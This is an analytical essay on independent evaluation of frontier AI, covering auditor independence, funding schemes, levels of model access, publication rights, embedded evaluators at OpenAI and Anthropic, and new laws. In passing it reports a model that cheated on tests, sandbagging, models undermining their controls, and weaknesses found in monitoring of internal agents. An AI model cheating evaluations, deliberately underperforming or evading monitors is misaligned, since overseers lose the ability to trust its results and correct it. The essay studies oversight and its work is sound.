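Brundage and colleagues propose something broader, which they call frontier AI auditing. Auditors would check a developer's claims about safety and security, and compare its systems and practices with its own policies, regulations and good industry practice. They would look at the whole company, since a model can cause harm before release and a sound test result is of little use if the company ignores it. They would also choose their own measures instead of confirming that the company had correctly applied its preferred ones.

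The proposal includes several rules to protect auditors' independence. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, so readers could see if an auditor received a large amount of revenue from one developer, even without a limit on that revenue. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for companies to shop around for a favourable auditor. People moving between a developer and an auditor, in either direction, would have to observe a cooling-off period. Developers could correct factual errors through a structured process, but could not influence the conclusions.

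The proposal also describes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can support. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels, they accept less without checking it and examine more of the organisation.

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best of current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI.
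- AAL-2 requires more confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a fuller assessment of risks across the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

These levels are useful because independence doesn't guarantee assurance. An evaluator with no ties to the developer, working only with the public product, might write an honest report that establishes very little. The levels also show how far current audits are from detecting a company that wants to mislead its auditors. Even at AAL-2, auditors would have to trust some of what the developer tells them.

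Evaluators who work with the same company for years may also become too comfortable with it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests rotating evaluators and disclosing financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. Rotation is probably worthwhile, but Gujarat's time limits for auditors did not prevent widespread false reports.

### Ways to pay

Direct fees are the simplest arrangement. The company that creates the risk pays, and the supply of evaluators can grow with demand. The disadvantage is the dependence described above. Kalkar and colleagues would also bar evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate, following American restrictions on financial auditors. Otherwise an evaluator could charge little for a lenient evaluation in the hope of winning a much larger consulting contract.

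Philanthropy can fund evaluation without the developer's money, but it has limits. In a call for proposals that ran until April 2025, Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, offered grants for work on capability evaluation, which it expected to range from $200,000 to $5 million over six months to two years. A grant of that size can pay for a good research project or help start an organisation, but it is a less secure basis for a permanent service that has to be ready whenever a developer finishes a model. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient for this purpose.

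Donors may also have strong opinions about AI. They are less likely than a developer to want a particular model approved, but they can influence which dangers evaluators study and whom they hire. Kalkar and colleagues worry about uniformity among evaluators. Few people are qualified to do the work, and many of them share professional and social circles with the staff of frontier companies. They may also share assumptions about risk, which would remain even if someone else paid.

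A common fund can use developers' money to pay for evaluations without letting each developer choose the evaluator it pays. Tech Policy Press suggests that frontier companies pool resources in an AI Assessment Fund, and that the Frontier Model Forum convene its founding members to provide the initial money. This could start quickly and needs no legislation. But because contributions would be voluntary, the fund could run short if its evaluators displease the contributors.

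Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fund instead. It would work as follows:

1. A designation body decides which organisations are qualified, and for what kind of work. It carries out no evaluations itself.
2. The law requires companies to pay in advance, on a scale that reflects the size and difficulty of the work.
3. A separately governed fund administrator invites qualified evaluators to bid. Each bid is a plan that sets out the question, the methods and the evidence the evaluator needs.
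4. A committee with no voting members from the companies or the bidders checks the plans for quality, then compares the costs of those that are good enough.
5. The company can object to the chosen evaluator because of a documented conflict or lack of qualifications, but it cannot choose another one.
6. The administrator pays the evaluator for completing agreed stages of the work. The evaluator earns nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures.

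The last condition prevents bias, since an evaluator that earned a bonus for each failure would have a reason to exaggerate. The proposal also reserves some of the fund for replication and retesting, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block.

This resembles the Gujarat arrangement, except that a committee would choose evaluators, whereas Gujarat's researchers assigned auditors at random. The change makes sense because a team that is excellent at cyber tests may know nothing about virology. But it gives the committee considerable power, and evaluators might learn to write plans that please it. The proposal allows for rotation among equally suitable evaluators, which would limit this problem.

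The precedents offer partial support. American public companies must pay fees that fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors' work, and drug companies must pay fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's review of their trial results. These fees pay for checking the original work, but public companies still choose and pay the auditors who do it, and drug companies still run or commission their own trials.

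A British practice is closer to what Kalkar and colleagues want. The Financial Conduct Authority can require a firm to pay for an independent review of itself, and can either choose the reviewer or let the firm appoint one. These reviews examine particular concerns, so they do not show that a regulator could assign an evaluator for every important release.

Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content removed from Meta's platforms, shows what a voluntary arrangement can achieve. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust to support the board for six years. The trust holds the members' contracts, and Meta cannot end one without the consent of separate trustees. This protects individual members fairly well, but the board still relies on Meta for further money.

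Speed may be the hardest practical problem for a common fund. Kalkar and colleagues cite a gap of about two months between model releases at leading developers. A tender, an objection from the company and an evaluation lasting several weeks could take up most of that time. The administrator could save time by appointing an evaluator in advance for a series of models. This would let the evaluator build up knowledge, and would also give the evaluator and the developer longer to get used to each other.

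### Government institutes

Unlike a commercial evaluator, a government institute doesn't depend on developers' fees, and it can afford a large permanent staff. Britain's AI Security Institute says it has built one of the largest safety evaluation teams in the world since November 2023. Its stated purpose is to give governments evidence about the safety of frontier systems.

Governments may also have knowledge that private evaluators lack. This is clearest for nuclear weapons, because much of the relevant information is secret and private evaluators could not lawfully use it to write a realistic test. The same may be true of some cyberattacks, because intelligence agencies know what capable attackers are doing.

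However, a public budget does not guarantee access. The British institute generally tests unreleased models by agreement with developers and has no general power to block a release, so it has some of the same reasons as a nonprofit to stay on good terms with them. A developer could embarrass the institute by withdrawing cooperation, but could not bankrupt it.

Some governments rely on private evaluators for part of the work. Scale AI's *First Independent Model Evaluator for the USAISI* describes an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Developers could have Scale AI test their models and then choose whether to share the results with the institute. Scale AI argued that this would encourage voluntary testing and save the government the cost of building its own facilities. It probably would, but developers had little to fear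 from testing if they could withhold bad results. The government's involvement also did not address Scale AI's commercial ties to developers.

Public institutes differ greatly in what they can do alone. Adan and colleagues examined three joint tests by an international network of ten government institutes. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. In a 2025 test of AI agents, which carry out tasks with some autonomy, Singapore and the United Kingdom led the main work. Kenya's institute helped design tasks on fraud and phishing and translated material into Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran a model. A smaller country with its own institute may need to rely on another government's results.

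Independence from politics is a separate problem. Ministers can change an institute's priorities, cut its budget or replace its leaders, and they may want domestic AI companies to succeed. The two main institutes, in Britain and the United States, both dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. The British government said at the time that its institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, while the American government presented its new centre as favouring innovation. Neither change is evidence that anyone altered a test result, but a government, like a developer, can distort an evaluation by choosing which risks to test.

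Kalkar and colleagues say it may be wise to protect the body that designates evaluators from political changes, funding restrictions and government salary limits. They note that this body need not be part of a government. For instance, a nonprofit accredits American engineering degrees. Salary limits matter because a public evaluator has to recruit people whom frontier developers would also like to hire.

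### How much separation is best

Of the three main positions, the Frontier Model Forum's calls for the least separation between evaluator and developer. The Forum regards outside assessments as a complement to internal ones. Outsiders might, for example, confirm that the developer carried out its own assessment properly. Developers may bring them in at the times and depths most likely to produce useful information. That is a reasonable way to use scarce experts, but the developer would judge what was useful and could decide that an awkward test was not.

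Brundage and colleagues want auditing to become a profession, with accredited auditors from both businesses and charities. They would leave most of the work to private organisations because they doubt that governments alone would have enough expertise or move quickly enough. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would oversee the profession and could revoke accreditation, and the government would have final approval of the profession's standards. Companies could still choose their auditors, at least at first.

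Kalkar and colleagues would separate evaluators from the company further by no longer letting the company choose them. They also object to the focus on frontier companies and catastrophic risks, which they think lets developers set the agenda even when the evaluators are formally independent. They want evaluators to look at AI products in ordinary settings such as schools and recruitment. This is a fair criticism of evaluation in general, but it applies less to biological weapons or major cyberattacks, where waiting to see how people use the model would be a poor substitute for testing it first.

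Each of these proposals comes from people with a stake in the outcome. Developers fund the Forum, Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, and several of Kalkar's colleagues work for organisations concerned with AI evaluation. A rule requiring more outside evaluation would bring such organisations more work. Their arguments still deserve consideration, but these interests are a reason for the proposed disclosure rules to cover the proposers too.

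The main objection to greater separation between evaluators and developers is that evaluators would have less knowledge to draw on. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues weigh developers' expertise and access to their models against their conflicts of interest. They consider four ways of developing evaluations, from government-led work to development by AI companies, and offer nine criteria for deciding who is suitable. They allow that the best kind of organisation may depend on the risk. For example, an AI company may be well placed to write a test of automated AI research, while a government may be better placed to write one about nuclear weapons.

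Separation can also reduce the number of people available to do the work. A long cooling-off period would exclude many people who have recently trained or tested frontier models, and their knowledge might be out of date by the time it ended. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could form consortia or hire subcontractors to fill gaps in their skills. Kalkar and colleagues would invest in training and in tests of evaluators' competence, including some that evaluators could not distinguish from their normal work. These ideas are sensible, but training takes time, and most of the institutions in Kalkar's proposal either do not exist yet or have no mandate for this work.

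The objection is weaker if separation still lets developers provide information and technical help while someone else chooses the tests, runs them and writes the conclusions. In a case like the o3-mini comparison, an outside evaluator could try both the developer's method and its own and, if both were sound, rely on the higher score.

A developer that wants a low score might not offer its best methods, but developers use those methods when they want to advertise a model's ability at mathematics or programming. An outside evaluator could ask for the tools, prompts and computing budget behind the advertised scores and treat them as the minimum standard of elicitation for the dangerous-capability evaluation. These methods would need some adapting, since tools that help with mathematics may not help with a cyberattack. But a developer would find it difficult to explain why it had put much less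 effort into testing whether its model was dangerous than into getting the scores it advertised.

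## Access, confidentiality and the right to publish

An outside evaluator can ask for a developer's best prompts and tools only if it knows they exist. Even an evaluator with no ties to the company will find little in three days with a model that refuses most questions.

Before the public can learn of a danger from an outside evaluation, the evaluator has to find it, be willing to report it, and have the right to publish it. Let a, h and v be the probabilities of these steps, each assuming that the earlier ones succeeded. The public then learns of a danger with probability

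a × h × v.

As an invented example, suppose a is 20%, and h and v are both 90%. The public would hear of about 16% of dangers. A perfectly independent evaluator would raise h to 100%, but the total would only rise to 18%. Doubling a instead would raise the total to about 32%. Rules about fees, shareholdings and who chooses the evaluator mostly affect h, while a and v depend largely on what the developer allows.

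### What an evaluator needs

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time to test it. The paper relies on public documents, so some companies may give evaluators more access than it describes.

Without access before release, evaluators can test only the commercial product. Its safeguards can hide what the model can do, and query limits can leave too few results for reliable statistics. Any dangerous capability evaluators find is also already available to the public.

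With black-box access, evaluators can query an unreleased model and read its answers, but they can't look inside it. The developer can make this access much more useful by supplying a "helpful-only" version, without the trained refusals, and by letting evaluators switch off the filters around the model. The developer can also show them the chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. These measures reduce false negatives caused by refusals.

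An evaluator who can only query a model can still miss a rare dangerous behaviour. If the model shows the behaviour in a proportion p of attempts, the probability that n independent attempts all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a behaviour that appears once in a thousand attempts, an evaluator who makes 500 attempts has a 61% chance of never seeing it. With 5,000 attempts, the chance falls to 0.7%.

Grey-box access also lets evaluators see some of the model's internal workings and train it further on their own data. They can see log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to choose each possible next word or part of a word. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 30% of the time. An estimate from 25 attempts has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 25), or about nine percentage points, while the log-probabilities can give the 30% directly. Using them reduces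 both false positives and false negatives, because chance can push a score in either direction. Log-probabilities help less with a long cyberattack, which involves thousands of such choices. Further training mainly reduces false negatives, since it can bring out abilities that prompting did not.

White-box access lets evaluators examine and change the model's internal states as it runs. Such access is the best hope of catching sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. A model that sandbags consistently could go undetected through any number of ordinary tests. But Charnock and colleagues found that the evidence for white-box methods came from models that anyone can download. No outside evaluator appeared to have tried full white-box access on a closed model.

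Evaluators also need to know what they are testing. The paper describes several levels of disclosure for each of four kinds of information. The table gives examples of the lowest and highest levels, and of the mistakes each kind of information can help prevent.

| Information about | Lowest level | Highest level | Mistake it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Topics that the developer left out, and sensitive topics that it kept | The make-up of the datasets and how the developer filtered them | Failing to test for something the model has learned |
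| The released system | The developer's standing instructions and the tools available to the model | The design of the software around the model | Testing a weaker system than the one customers will use |
| The developer's own tests | Brief statements about the results | Full reports and transcripts | Mistaking poor testing for a lack of ability |
| Safeguards | A list of them | Filter settings and safety training data | Misjudging how well the safeguards work |

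A brief statement from the developer is weak evidence, because the evaluator usually can't check it. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such an assurance is still some evidence, because a company risks more by making a specific false statement than by staying silent.

Outside evaluators had only about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. In a week, an evaluator can run existing tests and try some obvious prompts, but probably can't design a new test or repair a broken one. If a fault in the test makes every attempt fail, the model can easily seem to lack the ability. More time also reduces false positives, because evaluators can repeat a surprising result before they report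 it. But the developer may change the model during a longer evaluation, so the version tested may differ from the one released.

The three parts of access depend on one another. An evaluator with three days can make little use of a thousand pages of internal results. Log-probabilities can partly make up for a lack of time, because they give a precise estimate from fewer attempts. But even complete information about the training data may not reveal a hidden behaviour that can be detected only by examining the model's internals.

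Charnock and colleagues combine the parts into three access levels (which are separate from the audit levels that Brundage and colleagues propose):

- AL1 consists of black-box access, mostly minimal information and at least 20 business days. It may be enough for a minor update or a model that poses little risk.
- AL2 adds grey-box access and more detail about the developer's tests and the released system. It suits a model with a significant jump in capabilities.
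- AL3 adds white-box access, comprehensive information and more than 20 business days. It suits cases where the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation.

They think developers could provide AL2 today without much risk to security. Deeper access carries some risk because outsiders can use log-probabilities to work out parts of a model's design. Developers can limit this risk by keeping the model on their own servers and giving evaluators temporary accounts. The remaining risk seems acceptable for the sake of a better test, although it is the developers' secrets that would be exposed.

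### A report that OpenAI could have blocked

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how confidentiality can limit an evaluator even when it has useful access. OpenAI gave METR both the final model and a version without the usual restrictions, along with the raw chain of thought. It also provided a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding software for tests and answered questions about the company's practices. Under the access taxonomy, this was a good form of black-box access, with some additional information.

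GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR did not trust its measurement of the model's time horizon. METR still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, relying partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the general trend in AI capabilities. An evaluator that bases a conclusion on a developer's private information may need the developer's permission to publish that conclusion.

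METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to review and approve its post. METR could freely publish anything that depended only on public information, but OpenAI had the legal right to refuse publication of conclusions about risk that depended on private information.

METR says the two organisations had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential material and would not pass judgement on conclusions about safety. It also says it made no changes to its conclusions, main points or tone because of the review, and no other changes that it considered a problem. There is no reason to doubt this, but METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". An informal understanding is most reliable when the findings are mild, as they were here. If METR had found something that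 threatened the release, OpenAI would have had a much stronger reason to use its legal right.

The possibility of a veto also affects how readers should interpret published reports. Suppose evaluators examine ten models and find serious problems in three, and developers block two of those three reports. Readers see eight reports, only one of which is alarming, so serious problems seem to affect 12.5% of models instead of 30%. If readers know that ten evaluations took place, they can treat the two missing reports as a warning. Developers should therefore announce outside evaluations before anyone knows the results.

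METR defends the arrangement by arguing that developers can share more technical detail if they know it will stay confidential, which is presumably true of many of them. METR also considers it very reasonable for a company to check a report for trade secrets, and it supports trying out new kinds of evaluation before adding the friction of formal oversight.

Readers who can't see the confidential parts of a report can still get an outside opinion on whether the developer had a good reason to remove them. Anthropic has let METR read full versions of its reports on sabotage risk, which assess whether a model might undermine the people and systems around it. METR (2025) commented publicly on the passages that Anthropic had removed from its report on Claude Opus 4, and found the removals justified on balance. METR (2026) used four criteria to assess the removals from a similar report on Claude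 Opus 4.6.

The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation also had a limit that no publication rule could fix. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model's bad behaviour was so obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. But if a later model behaved better, METR thought an ordinary pre-release evaluation could not establish whether it had improved or had learned to avoid detection, because that would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

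### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are supposed to have that access, usually by working in the developer's offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which Charnock and others published in September 2026, argues that working on site can also be safer for the developer than remote access, because evaluators can use company computers in a supervised room instead of connecting over the internet.

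According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents, and found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. METR said one would have been very hard to notice without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems. This is good evidence that access can reduce false negatives, at least in tests of safeguards.

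METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, had a harder time at OpenAI when they investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved or examine the relevant infrastructure data directly. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, as saying that the agents' work was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". The planned two-day visit grew to six days over three visits, and OpenAI provided a more complete set of transcripts only on the last one, after the investigators had pointed out gaps. A strict two-day limit would have left them with worse evidence, and perhaps no way of knowing that it was worse.

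The two nonprofits also tested OpenAI's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each sent one researcher, who was escorted and used an OpenAI device that stayed in the building. They found several new weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed all those affecting its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators had agreed to let OpenAI remove sensitive information and could not independently disclose what it removed. They had better access than METR had to GPT-5.6 Sol, but the public learned less about the limits on what they could publish.

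### Seven choices

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* sets out seven questions that a developer and an evaluator should settle in advance. It focuses mainly on risk from AI that developers use internally, but most of the questions apply to any embedded assessment.

| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of AI agents, limits on what agents can do, and whether models behave as intended | At least these three areas |
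| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff and documents | All of them, with the access of employees who do similar work |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible period or continuously | Continuously |
| When do they visit? | By agreement, on a schedule, after certain events or unannounced | Regular visits, plus visits after major events, until continuous access is possible |
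| What terms apply? | Rules on access, secrecy, independence and legal protection | Agree them before the work starts |
| What can the public see? | Nothing, a notice that the review happened, a summary or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months, with the evaluator in control of its content |
| Who hears about serious concerns? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board or a government | A senior employee, then the board, and eventually a government if nothing else works |

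Evaluators with access to systems, staff and documents can check each source against the others. A document may describe a rule that nobody follows. Staff can explain what happens in practice, but they may forget or withhold details. Direct tests of the systems can show whether either account is correct.

A developer that can decide when to invite evaluators may do so when it expects a good result. A fixed schedule removes this choice but gives the developer time to prepare. Inspectors in the nuclear and food industries sometimes arrive unannounced for that reason, but an AI developer would need time to arrange secure devices and supervision. Continuous access would avoid most of these problems, but it would require many more evaluators than are now available, and they would have to stay independent while working alongside the same people every day.

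Under the recommendations, a developer could remove sensitive information from a report, but not information that is merely unfavourable. Evaluators would also say whether any removals affected their conclusions. The discussion of legal risks includes a less convincing idea, an exit clause that would let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish. A developer would be most likely to use it after a bad result, when the public most needs the report.

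### Pledges and the dispute over editorial control

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He promised a team with ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's.

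Both companies also promised evaluators independence in what they publish. Amodei wanted evaluators to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks as saying that both companies were seeking strict control over publication as recently as 5 October. One person familiar with the matter said Anthropic's position towards some evaluators seemed to have softened by 8 October.

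Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while the two sides got to know each other. Anthropic had named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but the details of access and reporting were not yet settled.

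OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to remove confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major removals. This is better than a veto over the whole report, but the company still decides what is confidential. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

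It is understandable for a company to want to approve what a new evaluator publishes, since it has little idea how carefully the firm will handle its secrets. But new evaluators are also the least able to resist, because they have the most to lose from a bad start. Anthropic could check reports for secrets without approving their conclusions, as OpenAI says it does.

Evaluators published a letter, signed by more than 200 researchers, setting out their minimum conditions: control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

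### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce that differ considerably from one another. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, and Transluce is a nonprofit research lab. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and earlier versions of models.

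| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own controls or those of later models | Six people for four months, with agreed models, periods and questions |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings |
| METR | Dangerous or unexpected behaviour, and whether OpenAI's monitoring detects it | METR has freedom in how it looks for bad behaviour, but the scope of the monitoring work was still under discussion |
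| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour are good enough | Six weeks from early December, without payment from OpenAI |

Most of this work concerns how models behave and how well OpenAI monitors them, so it won't directly show whether a model has crossed a threshold for biological or cyber capabilities. It could still improve tests for those capabilities, for example by finding out whether training encourages a model to hide what it can do.

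Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an agreement under which the team will study whether training rewards a model's attempts to undermine its controls, whether tests can provoke such attempts, whether they occur when OpenAI uses the model internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind them. For this work, Apollo can see relevant code, datasets and training records, and can query versions of the model from partway through training.

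OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI agreed not to hide information merely because it is unfavourable. It also says that Apollo can publish its own conclusions, but that OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence Apollo publishes. Apollo may explain the conditions and limits of its work, a right it calls "meta-transparency". Readers may therefore know that evidence is missing but be unable to judge whether that evidence supports Apollo's conclusion.

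OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) adds that Apollo has to send any follow-up about confidential information through the company. OpenAI also has an attestation process, through which it can provide a formal statement about something evaluators learned informally, according to Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, which draws on NPR's reporting. A formal statement is firmer evidence than an informal remark, and OpenAI would be responsible for its accuracy. But OpenAI would choose the wording, and its managers might be able to guess who had made the remark.

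Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of the pilot. OpenAI pays for computing and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove private information.

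Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. This is a serious restriction, because OpenAI's internal models may be more capable than any model it sells. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people outside OpenAI's management will see those results. Transluce can take complaints about access or removals directly to that committee.

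### Whether the pilots meet the pledge

Transluce and METR do not appear to have the same access as employees. Transluce says that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee, and an employee would not normally need permission to talk to most colleagues. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. METR's proposal ideally asked for the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

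Critics object most strongly to the limits on conversations. Evaluators can have substantive discussions only with OpenAI-approved staff and have no access to the company's internal Slack. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that open conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. The objection is sound because an evaluator cannot request a document it has never heard of. Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI employee who was the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, said that the programme treats evaluators like contractors hired for particular tasks. Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, also criticises the differences in access and time between the four evaluators.

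OpenAI replies that the industry has no established standards for this work, and says it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not agreed on the details.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (28 November 2026) takes a fair middle position. He welcomes credible evaluators doing valuable work that nobody forced OpenAI to permit, but says the pilots do not meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI linked them to the September White House accord without mentioning Altman's stronger promise, and fears the company may be retreating from that promise. A pilot is a sensible way to begin, and the 2027 assessment should show whether he is right.

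### Trade secrets and capture

OpenAI and Anthropic have good reason to worry about secrets, because evaluators may overhear a conversation about an unrelated project, or learn how a company solves technical problems and carry that knowledge to a rival. According to Reuters, the proposed protections include having company staff watch evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

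These rules can make evaluations less independent. An employee is less likely to admit that a test was rushed if a colleague is listening. A ban on working for two developers at once is reasonable for individuals, but if it applied to whole organisations, each would depend heavily on one company for access. A cooling-off period before an evaluator can join a competitor seems better protection. As *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out, evaluators under strict rules could pose less of a risk than the company's own employees, who may be able to move straight to a rival.

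The harder cases involve information that is both a trade secret and evidence about risk. For example, knowing how much computing power a company used to train a model could help a rival, but it could also help someone judge whether the model is far more capable than the last one. An independent person with access to the full text could decide such cases. METR did something similar when it reviewed Anthropic's removals, though it could only comment on them.

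AI developers may also worry that a court will order them to hand over an evaluator's notes. A US federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Agreements can require evaluators to warn the developer about legal demands and to seek confidential treatment, but they cannot eliminate the risk.

Working inside a company also increases the risk of capture, in which evaluators become too comfortable with the company they assess. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that colleagues who are not embedded periodically review the findings.

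Evaluators can also hold back to protect future access. After feedback from OpenAI, METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report. They said nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, and they stood by their findings. But they also told readers that some of their drafting and editing decisions reflected a concern that a harsher approach might deter developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the balance of power between evaluators and AI companies as lopsided.

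### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators rely on employees who are willing to talk to them, which is why a dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 attracted so much attention. The company dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Korbak and Mikita Balesni, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to embedded assessments.

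The public evidence does not settle who is right. The accounts may be partly compatible, since an employee could break a rule on confidential information by telling evaluators something relevant to safety. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. He has an obvious interest in the dispute, but if even some employees share that fear, evaluators will learn less from them.

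OpenAI could reduce the problem without giving evaluators access to all its files. It could tell staff in writing what they may discuss with evaluators, promise not to punish honest mistakes, and let them take safety concerns to evaluators without first telling a manager. Evaluators could then report whether anyone had raised concerns this way, without naming them or revealing any secrets.

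## What laws and voluntary accords require

METR, Apollo Research and the other evaluators work inside AI companies because the companies agreed to let them in. A law could take that decision away from the companies, and the European Union and several American states have gone some way towards doing so.

These laws may require a developer to let an outsider test what its model can do, or to let an auditor check whether the developer followed its own framework. The two duties are easy to confuse. Suppose a framework requires a biology test for every new model and stronger safeguards at a score of 60%, and a new model scores 50%. An auditor can confirm that staff ran the test, recorded the score honestly and followed the policy. If better elicitation would have raised the score to 70%, the auditor may never find out. An independent tester might get the 70% score, but wouldn't necessarily learn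 that the company had ignored its policy on another occasion.

Even specialists confuse audits with tests. Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026) classes the new Illinois audit as a "testing requirement", although the auditor doesn't have to test any models.

| Measure | Who it covers | What an outsider examines | Can a developer decline? | Status in December 2026 |
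|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign and have the most capable models | The model's capabilities and other risks | Yes, by not signing or by using an exception | In use |
| European Commission's own evaluations | Developers of general-purpose models | Compliance with the AI Act, or a serious risk | No | Power available since August 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Compliance with the law and the developer's framework | No | Audits start in 2028 |
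| California SB 813 | Organisations that want state designation | AI risks, if a company hires them | Yes | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Nothing new, since it regulates the auditors | Yes | Auditors must register by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Companies that volunteer | AI systems, against state standards | Yes | Enacted as a pilot |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Whatever the developer chooses | Yes | Takes effect in January 2027 |
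| FRONTIER AI Act | The largest frontier developers | Whether they are reducing catastrophic risks | No, if it passes | Proposed |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | Matters for an external auditor | Yes | Signed, but not enforceable |

### The European Union

The European Union comes closest to requiring independent capability tests. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can use a Code of Practice to show that they meet these duties. The Code's safety chapter, which the European Commission (2025) published in July, names four risks that developers must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and large-scale manipulation.

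A company that signs the Code must appoint independent external evaluators to test the model, in addition to testing it itself. These evaluators must not depend on the company financially, operationally or for management, and must reach their conclusions free from its control. The definition is strong, but the company still chooses the evaluator, and the Code doesn't specify how much income from one developer would count as financial dependence.

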